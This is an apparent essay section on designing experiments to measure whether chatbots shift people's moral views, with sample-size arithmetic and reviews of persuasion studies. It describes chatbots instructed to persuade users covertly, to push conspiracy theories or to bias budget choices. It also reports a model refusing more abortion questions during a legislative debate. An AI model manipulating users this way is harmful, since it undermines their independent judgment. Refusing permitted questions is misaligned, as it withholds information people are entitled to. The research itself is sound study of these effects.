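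Researchers should test factual knowledge with a quiz, because people are poor judges of what a chatbot has taught them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, people's suspicion that their partner was making things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of false claims in the conversation. The comparison group should be free to search the web, because a gain in knowledge may come from looking things up and not from the chatbot. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that chatbots and web searches taught people about equally well.

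Researchers could test whether people can state the opposing case by asking them to write it and having real opponents rate the result. An opponent of assisted dying would do well if supporters thought a fellow supporter had written the text. Open-mindedness is easier to measure, but it is weaker evidence of this ability because people can accept that they may be wrong without being able to say why. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of 400 people, conversations with an AI raised participants' intellectual humility (their readiness to accept that they may be wrong) by 0.41 standard deviations, and the effect was just as large two weeks later.

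It is harder to test whether people stand by a view after learning how the chatbot was trying to influence them. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), participants who had chosen a book learned which products had sponsors, then decided again whether to keep the book or take a cash bonus. The share who kept it fell by only 1.2 percentage points in one condition and 3.2 in another. Participants may have kept the book because they were happy with it or because they wanted to look consistent. The Transmitter reports that most users of the biased autocomplete assistants called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and that explaining the bias did not undo its effect.

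In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told participants that a chatbot had misled them, then used another chatbot to rebut the false claims. After this fuller correction, belief in the conspiracy theory fell below its starting level. A fair test of a moral view would likewise reveal the chatbot's instructions, present the best opposing arguments and only then ask people what they think.

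The timing of a warning also matters. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), researchers told some participants about the chatbot's motives before the conversation. That can show whether people are able to protect themselves, but not whether they would stand by a view they have already formed. A warning can also make a good argument less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT became less persuasive about mainstream economics after researchers warned people that its sources favored the other party.

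Attitudes and behavior can change independently, so a study has to measure both in the same people. In one experiment in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, a persuasive conversation with a chatbot made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition with their name and email address. The conversation increased signing mostly among people who already supported the cause, but changed attitudes mostly among those who didn't. A signature may therefore mean that the chatbot prompted someone to act without changing their moral view.

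Both kinds of effect can also fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that the AI's effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 when people were contacted again five to ten months later. In another experiment by the same researchers, AI raised the average donation out of a £1 bonus by 21 pence, but about four and a half months later they detected no effect on a new donation.

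### Assigning people to opposed models

Suppose researchers randomly assign people to one of two models with opposed moral leanings, and both groups come to share their model's view. The change must depend more on the model than on the merits of the question, which are the same for everyone.

Jakesch and colleagues used this design in 2023 with writing assistants that favored or criticized social media. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Fisher, Feng and colleagues asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to divide a city's budget with help from a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. Democrats with the conservative chatbot cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average, while Republicans with the liberal one raised it by 5.0. People who noticed the bias seemed to be influenced just as much.

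A short calculation separates the effect of the assigned model from movement that both groups share. Let a be how far model A's users move towards A's side, and b how far model B's users move towards B's side, both compared with a control group. Then

part that depends on the model = (a + b) / 2

part that both groups share = (a − b) / 2

If a chatbot that favors assisted dying raises support by 2 points and one that opposes it lowers support by 2, then a and b are both 2, and the whole effect depends on which chatbot people use. If both chatbots raise support by 2 points, then a is 2 and b is −2, and the whole effect is the same in both groups.

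In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people spoke with chatbots that took opposing stances ("not far enough" and "too far") but had no instructions to persuade. The table shows the calculation for that experiment and for the second study by Lyu and colleagues, which had a control group. The units for Lyu's study are standard deviations.

| Outcome | a | b | Depends on the model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
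| Opinion in *The AI's Poker Face* | 0.96 ("not far enough") | 0.38 ("too far") | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Utilitarian inclination | 0.61 (utilitarian chatbot) | 0.60 (deontological chatbot) | 0.605 | 0.005 |
| Deontological inclination | 0.63 (deontological chatbot) | 0.10 (utilitarian chatbot) | 0.365 | 0.265 |

Utilitarian inclination rose with the utilitarian chatbot and fell by the same amount with the deontological one. Deontological inclination rose with the deontological chatbot but hardly fell with the utilitarian one.

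The two inclinations have separate scores, so both can rise in the same person. Ann, in the earlier example, rejected the harmful act in nine of ten congruent dilemmas and six of ten incongruent ones, which gave her a utilitarian score of 0.3 and a deontological score of about 0.86. If she later rejected the act in the tenth congruent dilemma too, her utilitarian score would rise to 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 and her deontological score to 0.6 / 0.6 = 1.

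So if one chatbot makes its users more deontological and the other makes them more utilitarian, both groups may have learned to notice something that matters. The equal and opposite movement in utilitarian inclination is harder to explain that way, because at most one group can have moved in the right direction, unless both started out wrong on opposite sides. Researchers could compare verdicts on the incongruent dilemmas alone, where the two chatbots should recommend opposite actions.

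Even then, people who follow opposed models may be responding to reasons. A juror who hears only the prosecution can sensibly lean towards conviction, and one who hears only the defense towards acquittal. Researchers could therefore have half of each group switch to the opposed model midway. Those who switch hear both sets of arguments, so if they are weighing reasons, their views should end up similar on average, whichever model they used first. If they mostly agree with the model they used last, even some weeks afterwards, the model matters more than the reasons.

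A study could also restrict the models to honest arguments. Costello and colleagues found that chatbots moved people about as far towards a conspiracy theory as away from it. When the researchers told the chatbots to use only accurate information, those arguing for the theory lost about two-thirds of their effect, while those arguing against it kept most of theirs. If one side of a moral question lost much more of its influence than the other under this rule, that would be some evidence that its case rested on false claims. The test would be less informative about disputes over values, in which both sides may have the facts right.

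Both groups' views could move in the same direction even if people weren't responding to good reasons. The two models may have picked up the same assumptions in training, despite their opposed instructions. People may also reconsider simply because they have spent time on the question, so some participants should think about it without a chatbot.

Researchers should also include models that haven't been told to take sides, because people may respond differently to those in everyday use. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, found that voters who discussed a policy with a model moved 3.5 percentage points towards its position on average. But the effect came from models instructed to argue for one side. Without such instructions, the researchers found no effect and could rule out one of the size they had defined beforehand as meaningful.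 Some models also stood to the left of committed Democrats on one issue and to the right of committed Republicans on another, so researchers have to measure a model's leaning on each topic separately.

### Long-running studies so far

The closest study so far is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. In the summer of 2026, its researchers recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and gave them four weeks to get used to a chatbot built for the study. They then randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of the chatbot for eight weeks, and paid them $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

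One version of the chatbot had instructions to argue against the user's own view of universal basic income, briefly and only when the subject came up naturally. It moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of a single openly persuasive conversation. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it do so. Users whose usual topics gave it more chances to mention basic income were no more persuaded. Users of this version were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it.

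This is good evidence that a chatbot has little influence on a subject people rarely raise, but weaker evidence about moral advice, which people often ask for directly. The experiment also can't separate the three answers, because every group used a chatbot, the outcome was support for a policy, and participants chose between two underlying models. And because the chatbot was instructed to argue against each person's view, as the one in Hong Kong was, that instruction alone could have caused any narrowing in the range of views.

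*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) followed 770 Italian adults through four weekly chatbot conversations on subjects such as climate change and health misinformation. Each person kept to one of four models, which allows comparisons between models over time, but there was no comparison group without a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) randomly varied how 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks and collected more than 300,000 messages, but it studied outcomes such as emotional dependence, not moral views. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month experiment with 600 to 900 people that would compare free use of a chatbot with use of one designed to give balanced perspectives.

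### A field experiment that could decide the matter

A better experiment would last at least six months and randomly assign people to one of four groups:

- a chatbot that leans towards duties and rules
- a chatbot that leans towards overall benefit
- an ordinary chatbot with no added leaning
- web search but no chatbot

All three chatbots should run on the same LLM, so that neither side benefits from a more capable model. Participants would use their chatbot for whatever they liked. Because moral questions might seldom come up, a random half of each chatbot group would also bring it one moral problem a week. If the chatbots had little effect, comparing the halves would show whether this was because people resisted them or because moral questions rarely came up.

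Participants would take the tests in the table at the start, at the end and six months later. Some cases would have to be new each time, so that participants couldn't just repeat a verdict they remembered.

The experiment should cover several countries, including some whose majorities hold opposing views on a question such as same-sex marriage. Views could become more alike across countries even if people within each country disagreed as much as before.

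Researchers would also need to record whom participants talk to. If Ann changes her mind because of a chatbot and then persuades Ben, who doesn't use one, comparing the two will understate the chatbot's influence. People might also become more alike because they discuss moral questions less with friends who disagree. Participants could log such discussions and, with everyone's consent, record some of them. In some places, researchers could assign whole groups of friends to the same chatbot and compare them with groups that had none.

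Finally, the researchers should register their outcomes in advance, including how they will measure spread, because there are many possible measures and one may show a narrowing by chance. They should also commit to running the last survey whatever the earlier ones show. The eight-week experiment had a registered follow-up, but it was dropped because the first effect was so small, so the experiment can't show whether that effect lasted.

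### How many people would it take?

The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is none. For a difference in averages of d standard deviations, the number of people needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. If d is 0.2, n is 2 × 7.84 / 0.04, or about 390.

For a difference in spread, let r be the standard deviation in one group divided by that in the other. If the answers follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the number needed is approximately

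n = (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln r)²

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 5% fall in the standard deviation, r is 0.95 and ln r is −0.0513, so n is 7.84 / 0.00263, or about 3,000.

| Difference to detect | People per group |
|---|---|
| Averages differ by d = 0.5 | 60 |
| Averages differ by d = 0.2 | 390 |
| Averages differ by d = 0.1 | 1,600 |
| Standard deviation falls by 20% | 160 |
| Standard deviation falls by 10% | 710 |
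| Standard deviation falls by 5% | 3,000 |
| Standard deviation falls by 2% | 19,000 |

A study that easily detects a small shift can therefore miss homogenization. With 50 people per group, as in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the standard deviation would have to fall by about a third for researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The proposed six-month study, with two groups of 450, could detect a shift of about 0.19 standard deviations, but the standard deviation itself would have to fall by at least 12% for the study to detect homogenization.

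Large changes in spread show up even in small samples. In the second study by Lyu and colleagues, the standard deviation of utilitarian inclination was 1.04 among users of the utilitarian chatbot and 0.77 in the control group, which points to greater variety rather than homogenization. Detecting a difference that large takes only about 90 people per group, roughly the number they had.

These figures assume that researchers ignore people's answers from before the experiment. Using those answers greatly reduces the number of people needed to detect a change in an average. The eight-week experiment detected its effect of 0.034 with 2,566 people, partly because the researchers had measured each person's opinion six times beforehand. Without such measurements, a study would need about 13,600 people per group to detect an effect that small.

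Accounting for people's first answers reduces the sample needed to detect a change in spread, but by less than it does for a change in the average. If first and last answers have a correlation of 0.8, it cuts the number of people needed to detect a difference in averages of d = 0.2 from 390 to about 140, but the number needed to detect a 5% fall in spread only from 3,000 to about 1,800.

Some people will also drop out, as did about 19% of participants in the eight-week experiment before the final survey. At that rate, ending with 3,000 people in each of four groups means starting with about 15,000. The researchers emailed 4.97 million voters to enroll 4,423, so recruiting 15,000 the same way would take about 17 million emails. Participants could come from several countries, but testing for a 5% fall in each country separately would require 15,000 people per country.

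### What would get in the way

Most people have already been exposed to chatbots. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) cites a March 2026 poll in which 46% of Americans said they used AI to get news at least occasionally. People who avoid chatbots probably differ from everyone else in other ways, so a fair control group has to include users who agree to stop using them.

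Some people in the control group will not stop using chatbots completely. If they use chatbots half as much as the other group and the effect is proportional to use, the measured difference is halved and the study needs four times as many people, about 12,000 per group instead of 3,000. An experiment that starts now also can't detect any convergence that has already happened.

The models may change while the study is running. Metaxa and Engler point out that companies can adjust a model or its hidden instructions without announcing it, and that chatbots increasingly tailor their answers to what they have stored about each user. In their monitoring project, which puts the same questions to models every week, they found signs that GPT-5 refused more questions about abortion while Texas was debating a bill on abortion pills. The refusals returned to their usual level a week later.

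Researchers could avoid model updates by running a fixed model on their own computers, but after six months it would no longer resemble what most people use. For the ordinary chatbot, it may be better to accept the updates and record its answers to the same moral questions each week.

Random assignment lets researchers identify cause and effect, but it makes the study less realistic because people normally choose their own chatbot. Researchers could add a group that picks freely from the same chatbots. If its members mostly chose one that shared their leanings, results from the assigned groups would overstate how far chatbots pull people away from their existing views.

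Participants would also have to consent to months of possible influence on their moral views. People in the eight-week experiment knew they might see persuasive material, which may have made some of them wary.

No statistic can settle which moral standard to use. Suppose support for assisted dying rises in every chatbot group, and the users know more, can state the opposing case and still hold their new view a year later. Someone who believes killing is always wrong could accept all these findings and still think the users' views had become worse. Researchers can't resolve this disagreement, but before collecting data they could ask people on both sides which results they would count as an improvement.
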